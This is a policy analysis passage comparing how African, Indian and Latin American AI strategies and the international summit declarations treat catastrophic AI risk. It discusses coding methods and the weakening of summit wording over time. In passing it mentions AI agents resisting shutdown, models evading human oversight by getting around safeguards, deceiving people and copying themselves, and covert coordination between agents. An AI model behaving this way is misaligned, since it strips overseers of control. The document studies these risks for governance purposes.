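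The table compares the passages where each issuer describes risks and remedies. "Open" means those passages don't settle the point. For example, Rwanda's planned institutions and Colombia's risk-mitigation heading could cover all four routes or none.

| Text | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Biological or chemical weapons | Autonomous weapons and escalation | Mass disinformation or fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
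| African Union strategy, 2024 | Named; upgrade national cybersecurity | Not named | Named, with the false-forecast loop; expert group | Both named; media literacy and platform rules |
| Peace and Security Council, 2024–2026 | Named; continental cybersecurity programme | Not named | Named; "meaningful human control" and military frameworks | Disinformation named; monitoring and detection tools |
| Kenya, 2025 strategy | Named; general promise of safeguards | Not named | Not named | Disinformation named; general promise of safeguards |
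| Nigeria, 2024 draft | Data breaches; general risk framework | Not named, but "Existential Risks" could include them | "AI Arms Race" listed without explanation | Open |
| Rwanda, 2023 policy | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| South Africa, withdrawn 2026 draft | Open | Open | Autonomous weapons in the definition of AI | Open |
| India, 2025 guidelines | Named twice, with examples; CERT-In to monitor | Not named | Lethal autonomous weapons named; no specific measure | Disinformation named twice; content standards |
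| Latin American ministers, 2023–2026 | Information security as a principle | Not named in Santiago or Montevideo | Not named in Santiago or Montevideo | Specialist group on disinformation |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Rules for some infrastructure; incident reports | Not named, but "systemic risk" could include them | Ban on autonomous weapons | Senate removed the main provisions on disinformation |
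| Chile, Bill 16821-19 | Developers to resist outside tampering | Open | Open | Open |
| Colombia, CONPES 4144 | Open | Open | Open | Open |

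## How "responsible", "trustworthy" and "inclusive" change what safety means

Governments in these regions usually promise "responsible", "trustworthy" or "inclusive" AI, and treat safety as one part of that. A ministry can do a lot under these headings without addressing loss of control or large-scale misuse. It can also end up funding equipment and skills that work on those dangers would need.

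### How safety gets lost in a list

The change usually takes four steps:

1. Drafters write a list of principles in which safety stands beside fairness, privacy, transparency and others, without any ranking.
2. They give the whole list one name, such as "responsible AI".
3. Officials design grants, courses and assessments for the name, so work on any item counts.
4. Officials and applicants choose the items they can act on soonest.

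Suppose a science ministry has money for ten grants in responsible AI and wants results within a year. One university proposes to audit loan software for bias against women, using an established method and records supplied by a bank. Another proposes to test whether AI agents resist a shutdown command, which requires access to a frontier model, a lot of computing power and specialists who are hard to hire. If reviewers score feasibility, all ten grants may go to projects like the first. The ministry can then truthfully report ten responsible AI projects, but readers of the report won't see that safety research like the second proposal is missing, even though nobody decided to exclude it.

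India's AI programme chose projects on privacy, bias and explainability, which fits this pattern, as does the Latin American ministers' roadmap. But small budgets and UNESCO's mandate could have led to the same choices whatever label was used.

A long list of risks can still include the gravest ones clearly. In the annex that the African Union (AU) drew on, the UK government listed both discriminatory systems and instructions for biological weapons as significant risks, which it could do because each entry described a separate danger. Problems arise when officials can satisfy a label such as "trustworthy" without checking each risk it covers.

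### Where the words came from

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", by which it meant AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The second of its seven requirements, after human agency and oversight, was "technical robustness and safety". A month later, the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and several other governments adopted principles for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The fourth of the five principles covers robustness, security and safety. In UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, "safety and security" is one of ten principles.

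The OECD's wording reached Latin America directly through Chile and Mexico, which were members, and through Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru, which also signed up to the text in 2019. That June, the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text, which brought in India and South Africa. Nigeria's draft strategy and Chile's bill both copy the European phrase "technical robustness and safety". UNESCO staff supported the AU strategy and the Latin American ministerial process, and brought UNESCO's vocabulary to both.

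"Inclusive" is a development term that arrived with "responsible" and "trustworthy". The OECD calls its first principle "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". The African Union wants AI to promote the same three things, in the same order, and adds "cultural renaissance". Its wording probably derives from the OECD's text, either directly or through a later document based on it.

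India's wording has a more local source. MeitY's committee adapted a central bank report on the "responsible and ethical" use of AI in finance. A financial regulator has good reason to focus on customers whom a model treats unfairly and on decisions that nobody can explain.

The original texts contain more technical detail than their headings suggest, so a drafter could copy the name of a principle and leave out the detail an engineer could use. The European group's checklist asked developers whether they had a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. In May 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that shows undesired behaviour. The AU strategy, adopted two months later, has no such provision. UNESCO separates safety risks (unwanted harms) from security risks (vulnerabilities to attack), but the AU's definition of safe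 and secure AI covers only security risks.

### The AU's chapter on "Responsible, Safe and Secure AI"

The African Union's chapter on risk begins with a list of what AI must respect: human rights and dignity, then inclusion, culture and values, then safety and security. The first half of the chapter covers gender, inclusion and diversity, and the second covers safety. The first half warns that the spread of English-language generative models threatens Africa's languages and brings in the worldviews of richer countries.

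The AU proposes five actions for inclusion and five for safety. For inclusion, it wants governments to support AI in local languages, adapt applications to rural areas, encourage companies led by women, develop tools for people with disabilities, and assess AI systems before and after rollout for harm to disadvantaged groups. For safety, it wants an expert group, a centre of excellence, a conference, awareness-raising and better cybersecurity.

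The chapter's only action for checking a particular AI system before use is therefore about exclusion. An assessor following it might discover that a clinic's triage tool works badly in Wolof. Finding this could save lives, but the assessor would have no instruction to check whether staff could stop the tool if it began to act on its own.

The AU's guiding principles go further in this direction. One is that member states should "embrace a responsible AI concept" and avoid bias, wider inequality, the marginalisation of some groups, the loss of culture and identity, and growing technological gaps. Unsafe systems are not on that list. "Safety" appears under a different principle, "Peace and Prosperity", as something that everyone in African societies should enjoy. There it means public safety, which involves software only indirectly.

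At least one contributor to the AU strategy knew a wider meaning of AI safety. The AU thanks Rachel Adams, who is also the second author of a paper by Segun and colleagues published a year after the strategy. Segun and colleagues count existential, technical, ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms as matters of AI safety, and use "AI security" for protecting models, data and infrastructure against malicious interference. In those terms, the AU's definition of safety describes security. The AU has put too narrow a definition under a broad heading, whereas the usual worry is that broad terms dilute safety.

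### India's "Safe and Trusted AI"

India's guidelines are subtitled "Enabling Safe and Trusted AI Innovation", and they treat safety mostly as a means to innovation. According to the foreword, poor safety could slow adoption. This argument gives a powerful ministry whose main aim is growth its own reason to pay for safety tests. It also makes safety harder to dismiss as a foreign concern.

However, the argument covers only dangers that put users off. Farmers who get bad advice from a Tamil-language chatbot will stop using it. Few of them would stop because the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, so the ministry would not see that danger in adoption figures. The argument can also work against safety, because a minister who values safety for the sake of adoption has a reason to skip a test that would delay a popular product by three months.

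Trust is an even less reliable guide to safety, because people's trust in a technology can rise while it stays just as dangerous. The MeitY committee recommends increasing public trust and awareness through training and "publicity campaigns". The campaigns are meant to cover AI's risks as well as its capabilities, so an honest one might make people more wary, which an official whose target was trust would be unlikely to count as a success.

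The broad terms help in other places. The committee's main safeguard against loss of control is its proposal for human review and override, which it says is consistent with the principle "People First". A reader who has never worried about runaway AI can accept the safeguard because of that principle. The foreword also leaves room for "evolving conceptions of safety and trust", so a later committee could add tests for dangerous capabilities without changing the framework.

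The clearest benefit is in computing power. By the end of August 2025, the government was offering startups, researchers and developers more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at subsidised rates. The committee justifies wider access mainly by growth and adoption, but it also argues that developers need computing power to evaluate safety and check that guardrails work across a huge population. Some of the data it wants would serve a different purpose, such as testing whether AI systems treat Indians fairly.

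### Replacement, addition and carriage

These examples involve three effects that are easy to confuse. With replacement, "safety" stops referring to catastrophic risk and takes on another meaning. With addition, it still covers catastrophic risk but also includes harms such as exclusion or poor performance in local languages. With carriage, funding for a development aim, such as capacity-building (expanding a country's skills, data, computing power and institutions), also pays for something that frontier safety needs.

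| Effect | Possible case | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The AU borrowed a British list of threats and defined safety as protection from intruders | An earlier draft or source includes the danger, and neither the final text nor any companion policy does |
| Addition | India lists loss of control beside discrimination | The danger keeps its own measures, staff and budget as the list grows |
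| Carriage | India subsidises GPUs partly for safety tests | Usage records or published results show that people tested for dangerous capabilities |

Terms such as "responsible" can have displaced catastrophic risk only where a strategy's sources discussed it. A government that copied a list of principles from 2019 may have dropped nothing, because that list did not mention catastrophic risk. The evidence for displacement is stronger for the AU, whose source discussed biological weapons. But if the AU's drafters worked only from the source's summary, the word "responsible" did not cause the omission. Drafting notes or an interview with someone involved in the drafting could settle this.

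The effect of adding topics to AI safety is hard to judge from a text alone, because a document can list any number of duties but an institute has limited staff. If an AI safety institute with ten testers takes on bias, child safety and deepfakes without hiring anyone, it will probably do less work on loss of control, even as its list of duties grows. The staff time spent on each topic would be better evidence of its priority than the number of pages about it.

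Resources built for inclusion can also help with safety, but only if someone uses them to test for dangerous misuse. Segun and colleagues propose testing AI systems in more than 25 African languages as part of an early warning system. A laboratory in Nairobi might, for example, translate 500 health questions into Swahili to see whether a model answers them correctly. With the same translators, graders and access to the model, it could spend a few more days translating 500 requests for dangerous help and checking whether the model refuses them as reliably as in English. Without that second test, the project would improve health advice but would not show whether the model is easier to misuse in Swahili.

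The same applies to India's subsidised GPUs. Running 1% of the 38,000 GPUs for a month would provide about 275,000 GPU-hours, a generous allowance for safety testing. Most of the subsidy has gone to Indian generative models, but some of it could still support testing, because developers may use part of their allocation to test their own models. A breakdown of GPU use by purpose would show whether they do.

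*Safetywashing* (2024) describes how companies present general improvements in their models as progress on safety, often by reporting safety scores that rise with capability anyway. It proposes claiming safety progress only when safety has improved by more than capability alone would explain. A government could apply a similar rule to its budget, counting computing power as safety spending only when it is used for safety tests.

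### The case for a broad meaning

According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025), engineers have for decades taken safety to mean an acceptably low risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment, and have designed systems to meet that standard. Governments and researchers now press for a definition that also covers the ways AI reinforces unfair social arrangements.

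*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives the fullest philosophical defence of a broad meaning. It counts any research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. Part of its argument is that large and small harms often share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what was in its training text, so someone who studies one problem also learns about the other.

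Their other arguments are practical. If the field covers only catastrophic harm from future systems, they argue, it automatically gives less weight to present harms and leaves experts on those harms out of policy discussions. Companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting effective rules. Researchers can check their results much more easily on systems that already exist.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found by searching two academic databases and following up references from influential papers. The most common subject was errors caused by noisy or unusual data. The least common of the review's eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI agent will accept correction. The review concludes that AI safety has long included everyday engineering problems.

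Their method somewhat favours that result. One search term was "robust", which engineers often use when writing about noisy data. The two researchers acknowledge that the databases leave out online forums and many preprints, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The search also ended in November 2023. The review is good evidence that the field is broad, but weaker evidence of how much of the field is concerned with catastrophe.

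They also warn that tying safety to extinction could lead people who doubt the prediction to resist safety measures. A government official in these regions who thinks runaway AI is science fiction may still want hospitals to be able to switch off a faulty system, and could support a rule requiring this if nobody presented it as protection against the end of humanity. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that the focus on extinction sidelines safety engineers.

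The other main argument for wide participation is legitimacy. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, defends participation on the grounds that information about harm is scattered among many groups and that people trust decisions they helped to make. At a meeting described by Stanford Ethics in Society, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell linked participation to a technical problem. An AI system that optimizes an imperfect measure of what people want can score well while serving them badly, and designers who consult few people are more likely to choose a poor measure. The practical evidence so far is modest. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic reported that training a model on principles gathered from the public slightly improved its scores on tests of bias.

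### The case for separate names

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that using one name for efforts to prevent different AI risks leads to muddled work. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, he told Albergotti (2024) that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks", and he wants a different name for preventing each. The two also call for different skills. Someone checking a bank's loans for fairness can study thousands of past decisions, while someone trying to prevent extinction has no previous case to learn from.

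People worried about extinction helped to broaden the meaning of "AI safety", according to a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute. In *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety*, the director recalls that they adopted the term around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by including uncontroversial aims such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked well enough that some of them later needed a new term, "AI existential safety", for their original concern. This is one participant's memory, but it describes the same four steps from the perspective of the people whose term changed meaning.

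Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the fear that catastrophic risk will lose out under a broad meaning of safety. They argue that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if work on it reduced harm the most, though they suspect it would not. Their reply is sound if whoever sets priorities compares projects by the harm they prevent. The ministry with ten grants compared them by feasibility, and a real ministry also has to consider deadlines and donors.

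The AU did not adopt Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad meaning of safety. They explicitly include large-scale terrorism and harm from autonomous AI, neither of which fits the AU's definition, which is about keeping intruders out. They also exclude valuable work that doesn't aim to prevent harm, such as building a new AI tool for people with disabilities. Supporters of the broad meaning therefore have nearly as much reason as Yudkowsky to object to the AU's chapter.

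Some engineers reject both camps' vocabulary. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses the international standard's definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which requires somebody to decide how much risk is tolerable. The paper argues that society has not done so for AI, which leaves developers free to use the word "safety" as they like. Neither the AU's safety section nor India's safety principle sets a limit on tolerable risk, so neither gives officials grounds for saying that a system has failed.

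A narrower term can also leave out risks. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* reports that the renamed institute focused on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and explicitly excluded bias. Read literally, that focus would also exclude an AI system that escapes its operators, since no criminal is involved. The institute has continued to fund research on keeping AI under control, but a country that copied only the new name and description might not fund such work.

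Critics of the AI industry have a different fear, that activists who accept the broad meaning may end up checking audits instead of challenging how companies take data and exploit workers, as Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* warns. Governments outside the main AI powers also have reason to be wary of the narrow meaning. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that American rivalry with China can turn limits on the supply of advanced chips into a safety measure. A ministry in Nairobi or Brasília that is trying to buy such chips may then hear "safety" as an argument for refusing to sell them.

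Segun and colleagues worry that a purely technical approach to AI safety would overlook the economic and social harms to which Africa is especially exposed, so they include those harms in their definition. But they define AI security and AI alignment separately, and treat alignment as the technical work of making a system's goals match human intentions. A ministry could put all three under "responsible AI" and still publish what it spent on each.

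## Studies that count catastrophic risk in national strategies

No published study appears to count how often AI strategies from Africa, India and Latin America mention catastrophic risk. The closest studies code strategies for safety in general or score how well countries have prepared for AI. Most find that governments write far more about growth and ethics than about catastrophic risk, but several use categories too broad to show whether a strategy mentions loss of control.

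### Surveys of many strategies

In the largest comparison, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories, found 95 with a national strategy, and coded 74 national strategies and three regional ones, including the African Union's. They built their codebook while reading, then reread every text and marked each code as present (1) or absent (0).

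Support for AI research appears in 71 of the 74 national strategies and "Ethical AI Use" in 68. Human rights appear as a goal in 23 and national security in 15. The codebook has three codes that mention safety, but none for catastrophic, existential or frontier risk. One of the three, "Safe and Responsible AI", is among ten items under "Ethical AI Use", so a strategy with a paragraph on privacy and nothing on safety could count towards the 68.

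The codebook has no code for these risks, even though at least one strategy in the sample, Nigeria's 2024 text, lists "Existential Risks". The coding is also binary, so a single sentence counts the same as a whole chapter.

This sample underrepresents Latin America most because Faveri and Bhasin left out strategies not written in English. They report excluding 11, but their country list marks 20 as non-English. Six of those are in Spanish: the strategies of Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay. Brazil, Mexico and Peru are the only Latin American countries left.

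African national strategies match the African Union (AU) strategy more closely than European or Nordic-Baltic national strategies match their own regional ones. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little capacity of their own use the AU strategy as a template. If so, they may also copy its gap on loss of control. But copying can't explain all of the match, since Rwanda's policy is older than the AU strategy.

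Other researchers have used topic models, software that sorts texts into themes by finding words that often occur together. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) lists one such study, of 12 national strategies. The method is good at finding what governments write about most, but it would probably miss a subject like loss of control, which fills less than one page of India's guidelines, because the model would group those few sentences under a larger theme such as regulation.

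### Coding by a language model

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

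The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on 24 kinds of risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which reuses the results, defines 1 as no mention, 2 as a brief mention, and 3 as several sentences with clear and specific references. On that scale, Nigeria's unexplained "Existential Risks" would get a 2 and India's two passages on loss of control would get a 3, whereas a yes-or-no score would treat them the same.

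Multi-agent risks, which include the covert protocols that worry India's committee, were among the three least covered categories. However, the results provide almost no information about Africa, India or Latin America. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the project with CSET, warns that most of the documents are American and in English, and that the model tends to label risks as covered when they are not. The model also misapplied one category, "governance failure", which ranked among the most covered, so the initiative's *AI Governance Map* advises against using that result.

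### Thirteen African strategies read by hand

The best evidence for Africa comes from Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026). They read the strategies of 13 countries and the AU, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They considered topic modelling but judged the texts too few and too varied for it to give stable results.

They separate "proximate" safety, which covers problems such as disinformation, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" safety, which covers the concentration of power, the weakening of human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Loss of control falls in the structural group, but an AI-assisted pathogen attack doesn't clearly fit either group.

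| Safety rating of the strategy | Issuers |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

These ratings cover ethics, governance and risk management together, so Nigeria's "High" does not mean it has a plan for runaway AI. Iluobe and Selvan found that almost all safety discussion concerned proximate risks. They write in their findings that structural risks get little attention, but in their conclusion that these risks seemingly get none. Nigeria's list supports the first statement.

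Ethiopia's strategy rates medium to high on safety, but its leaders' statements rate low. The two researchers left out some statements because of language and translation problems. They don't report checking whether a second reader would give the same ratings. They also don't specify whether they rated South Africa's 2024 framework or the draft that the government withdrew in April 2026.

### Indexes that score countries

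The only study here that scores countries on existential risk is the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which Yi Zeng, an AI researcher in Beijing, introduced in February 2025. It scores 40 countries on six "pillars", one of which is planning by governments and companies to prevent existential risks from AI. It rates government planning as absent in all 40 countries.

The index requires a strategy against existential risk, not just a mention of it. The UK was counted as having none, even though its government had published a discussion of loss of control in 2023. The company ratings in the index cover only firms in the United States, Britain and China. The pillar therefore can't show whether an Indian or African government has thought about the problem.

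The overall scores mostly reflect other things, such as cybersecurity, research papers and attendance at summits. Argentina scored 27.9, India 27.5, Brazil 26.0, South Africa 24.9, Chile 22.1, Mexico 21.1, Colombia 19.6 and Peru 15.8, while the United States led with 76.0. The index did use a word list, but applied it to research papers, attributing 784 papers on AI safety to India and 277 to Brazil, compared with 9,521 to China.

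The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng co-led, is much newer and uses evidence up to 31 August 2026. It assesses 24 countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico and South Africa, on 22 indicators of how ready they are to deal with frontier AI. The indicators cover arrangements that are in operation, so a government gets no credit for wording alone.

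Five of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do once deployed, six for reporting incidents and near misses, and seven for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders. All three would matter if an AI agent escaped its operators' control. The World Internet Conference has a category for catastrophic risk and matches indicators to it, but doesn't score countries on it. Lower-middle- and low-income countries were weakest at technical testing and at assigning responsibility, though there were only three of them.

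*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) deals more directly with frontier AI, and its sample includes Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. The sample favours countries with economic, military or diplomatic weight, so it doesn't represent Africa or Latin America as a whole.

### Where the 26.8% comes from

Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. This is almost certainly not the share of strategies that discuss safety, though a reader could easily take it that way because the abstract introduces the figure with an analysis of national strategies.

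The AU has 55 members, and for any number of countries up to 55, only 11 out of 41 rounds to 26.8%. The figure probably comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI (June 2024), which has "safety, accuracy and reliability" as one of its 19 themes. Segun and six of the co-authors work at the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the index, and their paper cites the index on other points. The link to the index is an inference from the wording and the institution.

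That first edition covered 138 countries. Researchers answered the same questions for each country, on themes grouped under human rights, the governance of responsible AI, and the capacity to carry it out. For each theme, they looked for evidence of government frameworks (such as laws or guidelines), government actions, and work by universities, companies and civil society.

If this is the source, the figure means that 11 of 41 African countries had some activity on one theme. A country might qualify because its health ministry checked the accuracy of a diagnostic tool. The figure doesn't measure whether the activity worked, was enforced, or concerned loss of control or weapons. It also leaves out the AU members that the researchers didn't measure. Although the paper appeared in August 2025, its evidence would be older than the AU's strategy and the Kenyan, Nigerian and South African texts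 compared here.

The current edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) ranks Nigeria 38th with 45.93 points, India 46th, Egypt 48th, Kenya 50th, Argentina 65th, Rwanda 66th and South Africa 77th with 29.68. It ranks South Korea 37th, whereas the *Global Index for AI Safety* ranked it fourth of 40. That gap is too large to be explained by the difference in dates alone. A country can do well on AI safety research and badly on responsible AI, so neither index can replace the other.

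### A count by hand

Two texts are enough to show the uses and limits of a word count. One is the English version of the ministers' Montevideo Declaration of October 2024. The other is the first two-fifths of the guidelines from India's MeitY (the preface through the chapter on policy and regulation).

| Search term | Montevideo, about 1,100 words | India, about 7,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| "safety" | 1 | 20 |
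| "loss of control" | 0 | 2 |
| "catastrophic" | 0 | 0 |

Per thousand words, India's text has about three times as many hits for safety as the other text. Its total is twenty times as high, but it is also more than six times as long.

The 20 Indian hits are also weaker than they look, because none of them mentions a danger. Four are in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Five are in the title of a principle, "Safety, Resilience and Sustainability", though one of these is probably a duplicate from extracting the PDF's text. Another five pair safety with trust, and five concern safety research, tests or tools. The last is a phrase in the preface about balancing progress with safety.

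The two hits for "loss of control" are much more informative, because both come from the passage on AI agents that coordinate in secret. But the count stops just before the chapter on risk mitigation, which lists loss of control as a risk and has a heading about it. A search of only an executive summary would have found no hits.

The zero count for "catastrophic" is misleading in a different way. In the introduction, MeitY's committee notes that some experts expect AI to outperform humans in communication, scientific research and creative work within a decade, and asks what this would mean for governance. That question is about frontier AI, but the passage contains none of the three search terms.

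In the Montevideo text, "safety" appears once, in a list of areas that AI affects. "Ethics" and related words appear ten times, seven of them in the names of meetings, a working group and a UNESCO text. The keyword count misses the ministers' reference to "current and potential risks", which might include grave ones. Scoring that phrase as a mention of catastrophic risk would be wrong, but a human coder could mark it as unclear.

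### False hits and missed ones

A longer word list would find more matches, many of them irrelevant. "Disaster" would match the Latin American roadmap's guide to using AI against floods and fires, and "catastrophe" would match irrelevant uses in passages on climate change. "Extinction" would match the title of an article that Nigeria's draft cites. In the AU's strategy, "frontier AI" occurs only inside a web address.

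Translation can add or remove hits in a word count. "Safety" in the Montevideo text presumably translates *seguridad*, which a translator could equally have rendered as "security", and the count would then have been zero. The *Global Index for AI Safety* seems to have confused the two meanings. It lists Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security among national AI safety institutions, but the government notice it cites is about new tools against cybercrime, not about making AI safe. The mistake probably helped Argentina rank above every other Latin American country in the index.

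Publication dates distort comparisons too. Of the 74 strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's sample, 51 date from 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. If few of them mention frontier models, that is mostly because of when governments wrote them. Choosing a different document for the same country can also change the result. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* classes the United States as growth-oriented based on its 2025 action plan, but notes that a government text from March 2026 would put it in a different group.

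### What a sound comparison would need

A better study would start with the full texts, including annexes, in their original languages, which for Latin America means Spanish and Portuguese. It would record the date and legal status of each text. It would also compare texts from the same period, or at least separate those written before and after AI agents became capable of long tasks.

The researchers would also have to publish a codebook with examples of borderline cases, so that coders know, for instance, whether "Existential Risks" in a diagram counts as naming loss of control. Two people should then code every text separately and report how often they agree.

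Simple agreement is a poor measure when most answers are "no". Suppose two coders read 100 strategies, each finds five that name loss of control, and they agree on only one of the five. They both answer "no" for 91 texts, so they agree on 92 out of 100, which sounds excellent. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

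Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders disagree about nearly every text that either of them marked as mentioning the danger, and they should rewrite the codebook before anyone relies on their count. The same check would work for a language model and a human coder if the test set included enough texts that mention the danger.

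Finally, studies need to score measures separately from mentions, because a study that counted only mentions would rank Nigeria's draft above Brazil's bill. The draft mentions existential risk but proposes nothing specific against it. The bill would let a regulator suspend an AI system, although it doesn't explicitly mention loss of control.

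## What the same governments signed at international summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Six months later, all of them except Brazil endorsed a description of how such a model might evade human oversight. Their domestic texts, except India's, contain much less on either point. The summit declarations have since weakened, and the one from India's February 2026 summit doesn't contain the word "risk".

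### Bletchley Park, 2023

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of 28 countries and the European Union. The list includes all six countries, but not South Africa, Colombia, Mexico or the African Union (AU). "Signed" is a loose term because the declaration lists the countries as "represented", but the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that those attending "agreed to" it.

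The signatories agreed that substantial risks could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". These statements cover loss of control, large-scale misuse and biological risks, the last of which the AU, India and Kenya all leave out of their own texts.

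The declaration is weaker on the other three questions. Its only explanation is that people don't fully understand what frontier models can do, so the models are hard to predict. The governments wanted developers to test their systems. They also promised to build "risk-based policies across our countries", with testing tools and more public-sector expertise. They added that approaches might differ with national circumstances, which leaves a government free to do very little. They did not make any particular body responsible for this work.

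The next day, a smaller group met AI companies to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as the leaders of ten countries and the EU. The following May, the same eleven issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. The group did not include India or any government from Africa or Latin America.

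### Seoul, 2024

The strongest text any of these governments has endorsed is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from Chile, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda joined it on 22 May 2024, but Brazil is not listed.

The ministers replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", but were much more specific about how the harm might happen. A model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped "non-state actors" to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It could also pose one if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The ministers thus covered capability and propensity, two of the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues later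 set out.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe if not reduced. A model might cross one if it could guide an untrained person through a laboratory procedure that normally takes years to learn. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

The ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models "commercially or publicly available" in their jurisdictions, which bears directly on countries that import their AI. Read naturally, this covers an American chatbot sold in Lagos as well as a model built there. Their sentence on outside evaluations, by contrast, covers only models developed in their own jurisdictions. "Recognise our role" is much weaker than a promise, but neither Nigeria's draft strategy that August nor Kenya's strategy, ten months after the ministers'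 statement, has such a framework among its main concerns.

### Paris and New Delhi

The final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris, which France and India co-chaired, omits the thresholds. Participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". They wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, but described no severe harm it might cause.

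This weaker text drew more support from the three regions. Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda signed, and South Africa, Uruguay, Senegal, Morocco, Djibouti and the AU Commission joined them. The United States and Britain refused, arguing that the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security, according to *AI Summitry*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis.

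A year later in New Delhi, the AI Impact Summit (2026) produced a declaration centred on access to AI, economic growth, skills and energy efficiency. Its paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI" may retain wording from the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023, governments had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" especially urgent. In 2026, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later wording replaces "risks" with "security aspects", omits actions to address them, and describes the work as important rather than urgent. "Deepening our understanding" is a common phrase in diplomacy, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

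The participants recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary platform for technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. Someone could use it to share a test of whether a model resists shutdown, but no government or company has to contribute one. The word "frontier" appeared in a separate set of voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first concerns collecting evidence on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

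| Summit text | Countries and organisations | Uses of "risk" | Wording on severe harm | Wording on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 29 | 18 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 28 | 22 | "severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | Models that "evade human oversight" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 60 | 1 | None | None |
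| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 | 0 | None, only "potential security aspects" | None |

The New Delhi Declaration gained endorsements after the summit. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 on 21 February, and the Indian foreign ministry's list now has 92. The list includes Brazil, Chile, Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Rwanda, but not Nigeria, South Africa or the AU.

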